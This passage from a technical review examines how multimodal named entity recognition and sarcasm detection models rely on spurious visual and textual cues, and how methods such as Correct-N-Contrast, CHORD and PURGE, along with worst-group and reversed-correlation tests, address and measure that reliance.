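Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the code of UMT, the 2020 system by Yu and colleagues and the source of the older baseline scores. BERT splits unusual words into pieces, and the code trained the model to predict a special padding label for every piece after the first. This changed the sequence of tags the model learned. Removing these labels raised the score of that code's BERT-CRF from 71.74 to 72.53 on Twitter-2015 and from 84.20 to 84.48 on Twitter-2017.

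UMT hardly benefited from the same correction, so its lead over the text-only model fell from 1.09 to 0.43 points on Twitter-2015 and from 0.68 to 0.02 on Twitter-2017. The baseline reported for UMGF came from the same code, so Wang and colleagues suspect that a better text component wouldn't improve UMGF either. In their reruns, UMGF scored lower than their BERT-CRF on Twitter-2015 and only 0.09 points higher on Twitter-2017. Beating UMGF is therefore weak evidence that a system makes good use of images.

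Using a larger text model raises scores more than adding images does in DebiasCL. When Wang and colleagues replaced BERT with the larger language model XLM-RoBERTa, their text-only system scored 77.37 and 88.73 on the two datasets, about two points above DebiasCL on each.

### What the pictures contribute

Wang and colleagues also tested more directly whether a picture's content matters. ITA turns each picture into words by listing the detected objects, generating five captions and reading any text in the image. It appends these words to the tweet and feeds the result to BERT. With the right pictures, F1 rose from the text-only baseline of 74.79 to 75.15 on Twitter-2015, and from 85.18 to 85.78 on Twitter-2017. With pictures from randomly chosen tweets, F1 was slightly below the baseline, at 74.67 and 84.98. The picture's content therefore helps a little, adding 0.5 and 0.8 points compared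 with a random picture.

The full version of ITA adds a training step called cross-view alignment. The model labels each tweet twice, once with the picture's words and once without, and training pulls the second set of predictions towards the first. After this training, the model does as well without the picture as with it. With only the text, it scores higher than DebiasCL on Twitter-2015.

The model may still have learned something from the pictures during training. Alternatively, the benefit may come from the extra training objective, since making a model's predictions agree on two versions of an input can help regardless of what the second version contains. Aligning the predictions with those for random pictures would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues tested random pictures only without the alignment step.

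Two of their examples resemble the problem that DebiasCL is meant to solve. One tweet names three basketball players, as "LeBron Durant - Johnson". The picture's caption mentions two players, and ITA without alignment found only two people, joining the last two names into one. In the other tweet, the text contains two separate mentions of a person but the caption describes one woman, and the model again merged the names. The text-only baseline and ITA with alignment got both tweets right. Wang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate misleading pictures, so the cases don't show how often a model follows the number of people in a picture.

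Chen and colleagues studied when pictures help. They added pictures to BERT-CRF in several ways: by joining a single vector for the whole picture to each word's vector, through two attention mechanisms that weight parts of the picture, and through an automatically generated caption. The table gives F1 on Twitter-2015. Ambiguous names occur with more than one label, and unseen names don't occur in the training data with the label they have in the test data.

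| Model | All names | Ambiguous names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 71.48 | 63.33 | 65.36 |
| Joined picture vector | 71.46 | 66.67 | 65.13 |
| Visual attention | 69.80 | 71.55 | 63.10 |
| Co-attention | 71.71 | 65.04 | 65.40 |
| Caption | 71.49 | 68.93 | 64.35 |

Visual attention did best on ambiguous names, with a gain of 8.2 points, but worst overall, so an overall F1 can hide both the benefit and the harm from adding a picture. MNER was designed for ambiguous names, such as "Jordan". On unseen names, none of the methods improved noticeably on using the text alone. The breakdown for DebiasCL is by number of objects, so it doesn't show whether the system got better at resolving ambiguous names.

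Pictures also helped more when there was less text. In tweets of seven words or fewer, the text-only model did much worse than the models with pictures, but in longer tweets the models with pictures did only slightly better, and sometimes worse. Captions helped more when the training set was small. On a dataset of Snapchat posts, which are shorter and more closely related to their pictures, captions raised F1 from 50.57 to 51.18.

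In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took tweets from the larger version of Twitter-2017 that the text-only model had labelled correctly and the caption model had not. They replaced the generated captions with accurate ones written by hand. F1 on the 68 test tweets rose from 64.61 to 66.90. Most of the errors remained, so inaccurate captions were only a small part of the problem.

Their text-only score on Twitter-2015 is close to the weak baseline cited for DebiasCL and more than three points below Wang and colleagues' score. Some of the benefits they found might shrink with a better text model, especially on short tweets.

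### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

All the scores so far come from test tweets collected in the same way as the training tweets, so a model can rely on a spurious correlation from the training data without lowering its score. Xin Zhang and colleagues report no test on data with different statistics.

The paper that introduced UMGF had already run such a test by training models on one Twitter dataset and testing them on the other. The HamLearning paper later repeated the comparison. The table shows the results beside the ordinary scores.

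| System | 2015 to 2015 | 2017 to 2015 | 2017 to 2017 | 2015 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMT | 73.41 | 64.13 | 85.31 | 60.87 |
| UMGF | 74.85 | 66.21 | 85.51 | 62.74 |
| HamLearning | 76.49 | 67.98 | 87.13 | 64.70 |

The first year is the training set and the second is the test set. All three systems lose 8 to 10 points on Twitter-2015 and 22 to 25 on Twitter-2017. These losses are many times larger than DebiasCL's lead over UMGF. The order of the systems stays the same, although UMGF's score of 66.21 may be a misprint, because the precision and recall beside it give 64.8.

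A loss of this size doesn't prove that the models use visual shortcuts, because the datasets differ in topics, labelling and mix of name types. Locations make up 34% of the names in Twitter-2015's training set but 12% in Twitter-2017's. A text-only model would probably lose accuracy too, but the comparison doesn't include one, so we can't tell whether the pictures made the transfer better or worse.

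Shehzadi, Fraz and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a more recent design in *A Hybrid Multimodal Architecture for Named Entity Recognition on Social Media* (2026). Their model encodes the text with BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million tweets, and the picture with CLIP. For each word, a gate with values between 0 and 1 controls how much of the picture's vector reaches the word's representation. In principle, the gate can close when the picture is irrelevant.

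Even with the gate, the system did much worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The main measure is weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four types, weighted by how common each type is. It was 63.96 when the system was trained on Twitter-2015 and tested on Twitter-2017, and 64.17 in the other direction, compared with 75.97 when it was trained and tested on both datasets combined.

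The system transferred well on people's names, with an F1 of 85.8 on Twitter-2017 and 82.5 on Twitter-2015. It did much worse on organisations, finding only 37% of those in Twitter-2017 after training on Twitter-2015. Shehzadi and colleagues suggest that faces look alike in both datasets while logos vary, but the text may explain the result equally well, since Twitter-2015 has far fewer organisations to learn from.

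The true loss may be smaller than these averages suggest. The results by type leave out miscellaneous names, but the averages are so low that the system must have scored close to zero on them, compared with 48 on the combined data. This could happen without any failure to generalise if the two datasets use different labels for this type or define it differently. If the system had scored 48 here too, the averages would be about 6 or 7 points higher.

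The combined score isn't directly comparable either. Shehzadi and colleagues report 3,200 tweets in the combined test set, fewer than the 3,257 in the Twitter-2015 test set alone, so the combined system must have been tested on a different selection of tweets.

Their other experiments also support the view that the text model matters most. With BERT in place of BERTweet, adding the picture's vector to each word gave a weighted F1 of 72.30. Using the gate instead lowered it to 71.83, and then switching to BERTweet raised it to 75.97. They conclude that the gate works only with a good text model, but they didn't test BERTweet with simple addition or without pictures, so the improvement could come from BERTweet alone.

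### Shortcuts when a model must locate the names

F1 doesn't measure the evidence behind a label, but a harder version of the task, grounded multimodal named entity recognition, requires the model to show some of it. The model has to find each name, give its type, and either draw a box around what it refers to in the picture or state that the picture doesn't show it.

In *Beyond Unimodal Shortcuts*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal language models on this task and described two kinds of error. In the first, which they call visual bias, the model reports a name that it recognised from the picture but that isn't in the text, such as "Manchester United" in one case. In the second, textual bias, the model treats a name in the text as if it must be in the picture. For example, it assigned the name "Iggy" to a box around Kevin Durant, although it could recognise Durant from the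 picture alone.

To measure visual bias, Ma and colleagues counted the reported names that don't occur in the text.

| Model | Prompt or training | Reported names missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | short instruction | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | step-by-step reasoning | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | reasoning and three examples | 5.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | short instruction | 26.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | reasoning and three examples | 13.8% |
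| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | reasoning and three examples | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | the paper's training method | 0.1% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | reasoning and three examples | 24.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | the paper's training method | 0.2% |

Some of these errors may not come from the picture. A model may expand an abbreviation or correct a spelling, which also produces a name missing from the text. Running the models without pictures would show how many such cases there are. The large improvement from three examples suggests that the errors came partly from the models wrongly treating the task as listing everything they recognised.

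In training, the model first learns from written chains of reasoning that check whether each name is in the text, what type it has, and whether and where it appears in the picture. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct names, types and boxes, for correctly judging whether a name is visible, and for giving the right number of names. The last reward discourages errors like the one in the basketball example, because the correct number comes from the labelled text, not the picture.

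The next table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures are F1 scores.

| Training | Names and types | Names and boxes | Names, types and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2 | 65.1 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning stage only | 81.8 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| Both stages | 82.8 | 73.4 | 70.6 |

The method improved the combined score by about 8 points but the score for names and types by only 0.6. Ordinary MNER measures just names and types, so nearly all of this improvement would not have appeared in an MNER score. Two systems with almost the same MNER score can differ considerably in how well they connect names to the right parts of a picture. DebiasCL's scores therefore can't show whether its contrastive losses improved these connections, even if the gain in F1 is real.

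Part of the improvement may come from the training data. Ma and colleagues say the ordinary fine-tuning used the grounded task's training set, which has 7,000 examples. Their own method used 55,712 examples with written reasoning from three datasets, one of which is about locating things in pictures.

Textual bias was also harder to remove than visual bias. On a separate dataset, the models had to recognise when a description matched nothing in the picture. MiMo-VL-7B improved from 65.7% to 75.7% on one test set and from 69.6% to 71.9% on the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 70.6% to 74.7% on the first but fell from 70.2% to 69.7% on the second. After training, the models still drew a box in 24% to 30% of the cases where nothing in the picture matched the description.

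## Which training methods target the spurious feature itself?

Unlike density-guided mining and hard-negative weighting, several methods account for whether a sample follows or breaks a spurious correlation. They choose or create training examples in which the correlation fails. These methods differ in how much a researcher must know about the shortcut beforehand and in how much they lower average accuracy.

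### Pairs that break the correlation

A contrastive loss can make a spurious feature useless for matching if the positives share the anchor's label but differ in the feature, and the negatives share the feature but have a different label. For a waterbird on a lake, the positives would be waterbirds on land and the negatives landbirds on water.

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, used this rule with the supervised contrastive loss, in which class labels determine the positives and an anchor can have several of them. For an anchor $x$ with $M$ positives and $N$ negatives, the loss is

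$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{c(x,x_m^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{c(x,x_k^+)/\tau} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{c(x,x_n^-)/\tau}}.$$

Suppose one encoder represents only the background and another only the bird. Each gives two pictures a cosine similarity of 1 if they agree in that feature and 0 if they don't. For a waterbird on water, with two positives, two negatives and a temperature of 0.5, the losses are:

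| Choice of pairs | Background encoder | Bird encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water as positives, landbirds on land as negatives | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Waterbirds on land as positives, landbirds on water as negatives | 2.82 | 0.82 |

Because 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, pairs chosen by class alone mostly follow this correlation. An encoder that represents the background then has about the same loss as one that represents the bird. When the pairs break the correlation, only the encoder that represents the bird has a low loss.

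### Inferring the background from a first model's errors

The rule requires knowing the background of every picture, which datasets rarely label. Correct-N-Contrast estimates it from the predictions of an ordinary classifier, which tends to follow the background. If the classifier calls a waterbird a landbird, the bird was probably on land. The method has two stages:

1. It trains a classifier on the class labels and saves the predictions. Early stopping or strong regularisation keeps the classifier from memorising the exceptions.
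2. It trains a new model on a weighted sum of the classification loss and the contrastive loss. Positives have the anchor's class but a different saved prediction, and negatives have a different class but the same saved prediction.

With two classes and an anchor that the first model got right, all the positives and negatives are therefore pictures that it got wrong.

An earlier method, Just Train Twice, also uses a first model's errors, but repeats the misclassified examples more often in training. Group DRO needs each training example's true group (its combination of class and spurious feature) and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious features are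 mentions of demographic groups.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

On the two image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast nearly matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is 5 to 6 points lower than that of ordinary training. On CivilComments, its average accuracy is more than 10 points lower than that of ordinary training, and its worst-group accuracy is no better than that of Just Train Twice.

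Some loss of accuracy is expected if the correlation also holds in the test data, because the model no longer uses a cue that usually works. In another experiment, where colour matched the class of a handwritten digit in 99.5% of training images but was random in the test images, average accuracy rose from 20.1% to 90.9%.

The choice of pairs matters more than the contrastive loss itself. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues relaxed the rule in several ways and measured worst-group accuracy:

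| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5 | 88.8 |

On Waterbirds, a contrastive loss with pairs chosen by class alone did no better than ordinary training.

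They also prove that, within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most

$$B\,C_1 A + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(G/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $A$ is the largest average distance between the vectors of two groups in the class, which the contrastive loss is meant to reduce. $B$ limits the size of the final layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, $C_2$ is the highest possible loss, $G$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the number of samples in the smallest group, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With two groups, 100 samples in the smaller one and $\delta$ = 5%, the second term alone is 54% of the highest possible loss. The theorem explains why bringing the groups together should help, but it guarantees little for rare groups.

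Mistakes in the inferred groups can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy when exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare. In the digit experiment, using the true colours gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. Replacing 1% of the colour labels at random lowered it to 76.5%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 61.3%. Only 0.5% of the images were true exceptions, so even 1% noise creates a larger number of false ones.

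The first model must also make enough errors, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that a classifier with nearly 100% training accuracy leaves almost none to use. They also list Correct-N-Contrast among the methods that need group labels in the validation data.

PruSC needs neither group labels nor the first model's errors. It sorts the first model's vectors into eight clusters. For each anchor image, it uses images of the same class from other clusters as positives and images from the anchor's own cluster as negatives. It trains a mask that removes about half of the network's weights, then fine-tunes the rest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7%, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% to 91.0%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.9% to 82.5%, and average accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.4%. The method depends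 on the clusters following the spurious feature, which may be less true of Waterbirds.

### Pairs matched by object density

If object density were a shortcut in recognising names, the same rule would use names of the same type from pictures with different densities as positives, and names of different types from pictures with the same density as negatives. For example, a person's name in a post with a crowded picture would be paired with a person's name in a post with a sparse picture, and contrasted with a place name in a post with another crowded picture.

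Density is a continuous number, so a program would first have to divide it into ranges, such as low and high. If name $i$ has type $y_i$ and its picture falls into density range $b_i$, its positives and negatives are

$$P(i) = \{j : y_j = y_i,\ b_j \neq b_i\}, \qquad N(i) = \{j : y_j \neq y_i,\ b_j = b_i\}.$$

This method does not need a first model, because an object detector measures object density and the training data already labels the type of each name. The loss would have to compare the representations of individual names, since one post can contain names of several types.

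Small batches could leave names of rare types without a positive. A batch of sixteen tweets contains about 29 names. If 12% of names are miscellaneous, half of the pictures fall into each density range, and names are treated as independent, a miscellaneous name has no positive in about 18% of batches.

DebiasCL partly follows this rule, since its mined negatives have roughly the same object density as the anchor. But its contrastive loss does not use the types of the names, so nothing in it brings together person names from crowded and sparse images.

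The rule would leave real evidence intact. Portraits and crowds both show people, so an encoder could still use a visible person to recognise a person's name. But if object density also predicts entity types in the test tweets, a successful correction could lower the ordinary F1 score.

### Rewriting posts to reverse the label

Researchers can also write pairs that break a correlation when existing ones are scarce. *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (Jia, Xie and Jing, 2023) does this for a task in which a model decides whether a tweet with a picture is sarcastic. Some words appear more often in sarcastic tweets without being sarcastic themselves, and a model can use them as a shortcut.

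Each training tweet had two altered versions, one with the opposite label and one with the same label, both paired with the original picture. To make the opposite-label version of a sarcastic tweet, ChatGPT reversed its sentiment with as few changes as possible. For example, "What a fantastic hamburger!" above a picture of an unpleasant hamburger became "What a terrible hamburger!", which is sincere. For non-sarcastic tweets, ChatGPT wrote a sarcastic text about an object that appeared in both the original text and the picture. A program made the same-label versions by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing a few words.

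The contrastive loss pulls together tweets with the same label (positives) and pushes apart tweets with different labels (negatives). It multiplies each positive's score by $1-r$ and each negative's by $1+r$, where $r$ is the cosine similarity between the two tweets' representations. The weight on positives can't work as intended in the printed formula, because the logarithm turns it into a separate term, $-\log(1-r)$. This term has no effect if training treats the weight as fixed, and otherwise it pushes same-label tweets apart. The weight on negatives mildly emphasizes harder pairs, as measured by similarity, so the rewritten tweets are what target the word shortcut.

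To test the method, annotators edited 400 tweets from the ordinary test set just enough to reverse their labels. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the edited tweets.

| Model | Ordinary test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, picture only | 64.76 | 28.25 |
| RoBERTa, text only | 85.51 | 29.50 |
| Best earlier model on the edited test | 87.38 | 37.50 |
| Jia's method without the contrastive loss | 88.37 | 25.75 |
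| Jia's method without the weights | 88.33 | 64.75 |
| Jia's method without pictures | 87.67 | 61.25 |
| Jia's full method | 88.95 | 70.25 |

The improvement on the edited test is large and doesn't lower the score on the ordinary one. But the earlier models' scores exaggerate the improvement. A model that misses an edit keeps its old answer, which is now wrong if it was right before. The picture-only model can't detect the edits, so its low score doesn't measure reliance on visual shortcuts. Answering "not sarcastic" every time would score 60.5%, since 242 of the 400 edited tweets have that label.

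The test edits also resemble the rewritten training tweets. Removing the contrastive loss probably removed those tweets from training too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the loss or the extra data helped. Training an ordinary classifier on the same rewritten tweets would separate their effects.

Jia and colleagues had to know in advance that the shortcut was in the words. The equivalent for object statistics would be to edit the images, as in the fine-tuning on images with erased objects.

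### Subtracting what the context predicts

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) found shortcuts in both the text and the images of MMSD2.0, another collection of tweets for sarcasm detection. The word "weather" and objects such as a ceramic mug appeared disproportionately often with the sarcastic label.

Their method does not need a list of such cues. A multimodal language model hides the words that carry the main meaning, and an attention-based step does the same for the important parts of the picture. This leaves only the context. The simplest version compares the prediction for the full tweet, $p_0$, with those for the picture's context, $p_i$, and the text's context, $p_t$:

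$$\tilde p = p_0 - \alpha p_i - \beta p_t.$$

Suppose the model gives a tweet with a mug a 60% probability of being sarcastic, while the picture's context alone gives 80% and the text's context gives 50%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score for "sarcastic" is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the score for "not sarcastic" is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. The answer therefore changes from "sarcastic" to "not sarcastic".

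The full method trains three copies of the model, which Wu and colleagues call experts. One trains on ordinary tweets. The other two also train on context from pictures or texts with the wrong label attached, to discourage them from relying on that context. A separate model, the router, selects which experts to use for each tweet. Training on wrong labels could go too far, because a model that learns to predict the wrong label from the context is still relying on the context. A target of 50% for each label would teach it that the context is uninformative.

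The full method raised accuracy from 86.74% to 88.42% with Qwen2-VL and from 85.76% to 86.84% with InternVL2.5. Average accuracy did not fall, but training and use each took about three times as much computation. A single model trained on the same kind of context examples reached 88.13% with Qwen2-VL and needed almost no extra computation, so the experts and router added only 0.29 points.

The router sent 2,233 of the 2,409 test tweets to the ordinary expert alone, without a correction, and identified only 6.5% of the tweets that needed a correction for the picture. Accuracy would have been 92.40% with ideal routing, but that requires using the correct answers to choose the experts. All these tests also used ordinary tweets, in which a mug may still predict sarcasm, so the gains don't show that the models stopped relying on the mug.

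### Looking for exceptions with several encoders

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use several encoders to find samples that break a correlation. Their method, CHORD, leaves the original encoder unchanged and retrains only the final classifier. For each sample in each encoder, it computes

$$d = \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2 - \min_{u\neq y}\lVert z-\mu_u\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the sample's vector, $\mu_y$ is the centre of its own class and $\mu_u$ is the centre of another class. If $d$ is positive, the sample is an outlier that lies closer to another class than to its own.

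An outlier may be an exception to a spurious correlation, or it may be an unusual or mislabelled picture. CHORD therefore learns to scale the original encoder's coordinates to shrink the differences between the outliers and the rest of their class. It keeps only the outliers that then return to their own class.

Suppose one coordinate represents the bird and the other the background, with waterbirds centred at (1, 2) and landbirds at (−1, −2). A waterbird on land at (1, −2) has a squared distance of 16 from its own class's centre and 4 from the other, so $d$ is 12. CHORD moves each centre to the midpoint between the outliers and the rest, here (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If scaling then reduces the background coordinate to a tenth, the squared distances become 0.04 and 4.04, and the bird is closer to its own class's centre.

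The new classifier trains on equal numbers of these exceptions and ordinary samples. The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to identify how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 93.1 / 95.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 89.1 / 90.8 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 / 82.1 | 75.3 / 81.4 |
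| CivilComments | 57.1 / 92.3 | 80.5 / 88.2 |

Average accuracy falls by 0.7 to 4.8 points here, but it fell by 8.2 points on a set of chest X-rays. CHORD scores almost the same as Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA. Its larger lead on Waterbirds isn't a fair comparison, because CHORD retrains the classifier on the validation data. In the standard version of Waterbirds, the validation images show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background are much easier to find than in the training data.

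The extra encoders contribute. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original encoder alone and 89.1% with the six others. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the six encoders' outliers with random samples, accuracy fell to 75.3%.

CHORD can be used without knowing what the spurious feature is, but it assumes that the original encoder still represents the right evidence. A similar test might work for object density. A program could use density to select possible exceptions within each type of name, then check whether they return to their type after the scaling.

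### Unlearning the link between a cue and an object

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about whether an object is in a picture. The strongest version of its method, PURGE, collects two sets of pictures for each object and a cue that often accompanies it. For boats and water, the retain set shows boats without water and the forget set shows water without boats. Training minimises

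$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P(\text{yes}) + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P_0(\text{yes})}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is the model's probability before unlearning. This raises the probability of "yes" for boats without water and lowers it for water without boats. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the downward pressure eases slowly. When the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the pressure is still 77% of what it was at the start.

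The object and the cue never appear together in these two sets, so a model could also learn that water means there is no boat. To rule this out, the researchers have to test the model on pictures that contain both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MS-COCO training images.

| Picture contains | LLaVA-1.6, before | LLaVA-1.6, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
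| Object and cue | 60 | 83 | 70 | 87 |
| Object only | 52 | 77 | 65 | 80 |
| Cue only | 32 | 59 | 46 | 63 |
| Neither | 45 | 70 | 58 | 75 |

The models did not learn the reverse shortcut, since accuracy also rose when both the object and the cue were present. But accuracy rose by similar amounts in all four groups, which suggests that unlearning did not mainly remove the reliance on the cue. In pictures without the object, adding the cue lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 13 points before unlearning and 11 points after. For Qwen3-VL, it lowered accuracy by 12 points both times.

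The starting scores are also suspiciously low. LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" for 55% of the pictures with neither object nor cue. Hosseini and colleagues measured only 2.7% for LLaVA-v1.6 on MS-COCO pictures without the cue. They selected their pictures differently, but such a large gap suggests that PURGE partly taught the model to answer these questions properly.

Average accuracy did not suffer. On *MM-SpuBench*, 464 of LLaVA's 2,400 answers changed from wrong to right and only 18 from right to wrong.

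PURGE requires more information about the shortcut than CHORD does. For MS-COCO, it uses the dataset's object labels and finds the cues with the procedure of Hosseini and colleagues. A separate object detector confirmed the intended contents in about 91% of the retain pictures and 92% of the forget pictures. For Waterbirds, PURGE builds its sets from the background labels, so it depends on group labels there. It raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 81.3%.

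*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither labels nor training. For each picture, it selects the prompt templates, such as "a photo of a …", that produce the largest difference in similarity between the most and least similar classes. Across five models, this raised average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%, and average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%. For the CLIP version used with PURGE, however, worst-group accuracy rose only from 41.0% to 41.3%. A template can also produce a large difference by separating the backgrounds instead of the birds, and the selection rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

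## How can a fix be shown to generalise?

A fix generalises if the model stays accurate where the old correlation no longer holds. An ordinary test set can't show this, because it usually comes from the same data as the training set and contains the same correlation.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test cases follow the correlation and 100 break it. A model with 95% accuracy on the first kind and 45% on the second gets 855 + 45 = 900 cases right, so its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 45%. A second model with accuracies of 92% and 72% gets 828 + 72 = 900 cases right. The ordinary test gives both models the same score, but they differ once the mix of cases changes:

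| Share of test cases that follow the correlation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 82% |
| 10% | 50% | 74% |

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, produced this effect deliberately. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, which leave traces in the pixels that people hardly notice, and varied how many training images followed the assignment. As more of them did, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule and fell on the original test images.

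### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of correct answer and spurious feature. To measure it, researchers must know the feature in advance and label it in every test case.

The groups that matter most are often small, so their measured accuracy is noisy. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the first model's average accuracy runs from about 88% to 92%, but the interval for its worst group runs from 35% to 55%. Picking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also biases the worst-group figure downwards. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of eight groups of 100 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average.

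*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, covering 194 public CLIP-type models tested without further training. It measures ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars was introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), who pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the test images, neither the background nor the second object predicts the type of car.

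The table shows rank correlations across the 194 models. A value of 1 means the models are in the same order on both quantities, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are thus better at ordinary recognition but hardly better at resisting two misleading cues at once. Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13, so size seems to have no reliable effect on worst-group accuracy.

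Some individual changes are large. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. A shortcut is one possible reason, but a model that answers "urban" too often will also do badly on country cars, whatever surrounds them. The wording of the class descriptions matters too, since the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 with one prompt template to 0.19 with 80.

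The audit's evidence on data quality is weaker than its evidence on data size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to curation, because models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. But DFNDR-2B was introduced with one model family, MobileCLIP2, so architecture may explain part of the gap. Models trained on DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, a filtered and an unfiltered selection from the same web data, both averaged 62.0%. When architecture was held constant, curated and larger datasets still tended to give better results.

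### Reversing the correlation

A harder test reverses the link, so that following it produces wrong answers. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures, does this for the link between a question's first few words and its answer. It rearranges an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to questions beginning "Is there a …" might be "yes" in training and "no" in the test.

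*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can easily score well on such a test without understanding anything. One of the paper's programs ignores the image. It counts the training answers to each question type and guesses with the frequencies inverted, so if 90% of the training answers are "yes", it answers "no" 90% of the time. Another takes an ordinary trained model and rules out the answer that model scores highest. The table gives accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

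| Method | Reversed test | Held-out training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 79.5 |
| Ordinary model with its top answer ruled out | 82.4 | 44.1 |
| Random guesses with inverted frequencies | 83.3 | 55.4 |

The best published method in the comparison scored 72.8% on the reversed yes-or-no questions, less than the random guesser. Many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings, which favours this kind of inversion even if nobody intends it. They had also measured ordinary accuracy only after retraining the model on a more balanced dataset, where the loss in accuracy is barely visible.

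Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both the reversed test and held-out data that resembles the training set, and concentrating on questions with many possible answers, because inverted guessing doesn't help there. In one experiment, penalising the model for answering correctly when given a picture from another question raised the overall score on the reversed test from 38.8% to 51.2%. On questions with many possible answers, the score rose only from 44.0% to 46.0%, and accuracy on held-out questions of that kind fell from 55.7% to 53.4%.

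### Changing one thing in an image

Edited images give more direct evidence about the cause of an error. If an edit changes only one feature and the correct answer stays the same, any change in the model's answer must come from the edit. ODmAP@k, the erasure score for caption retrieval, applies this principle to objects that usually appear together.

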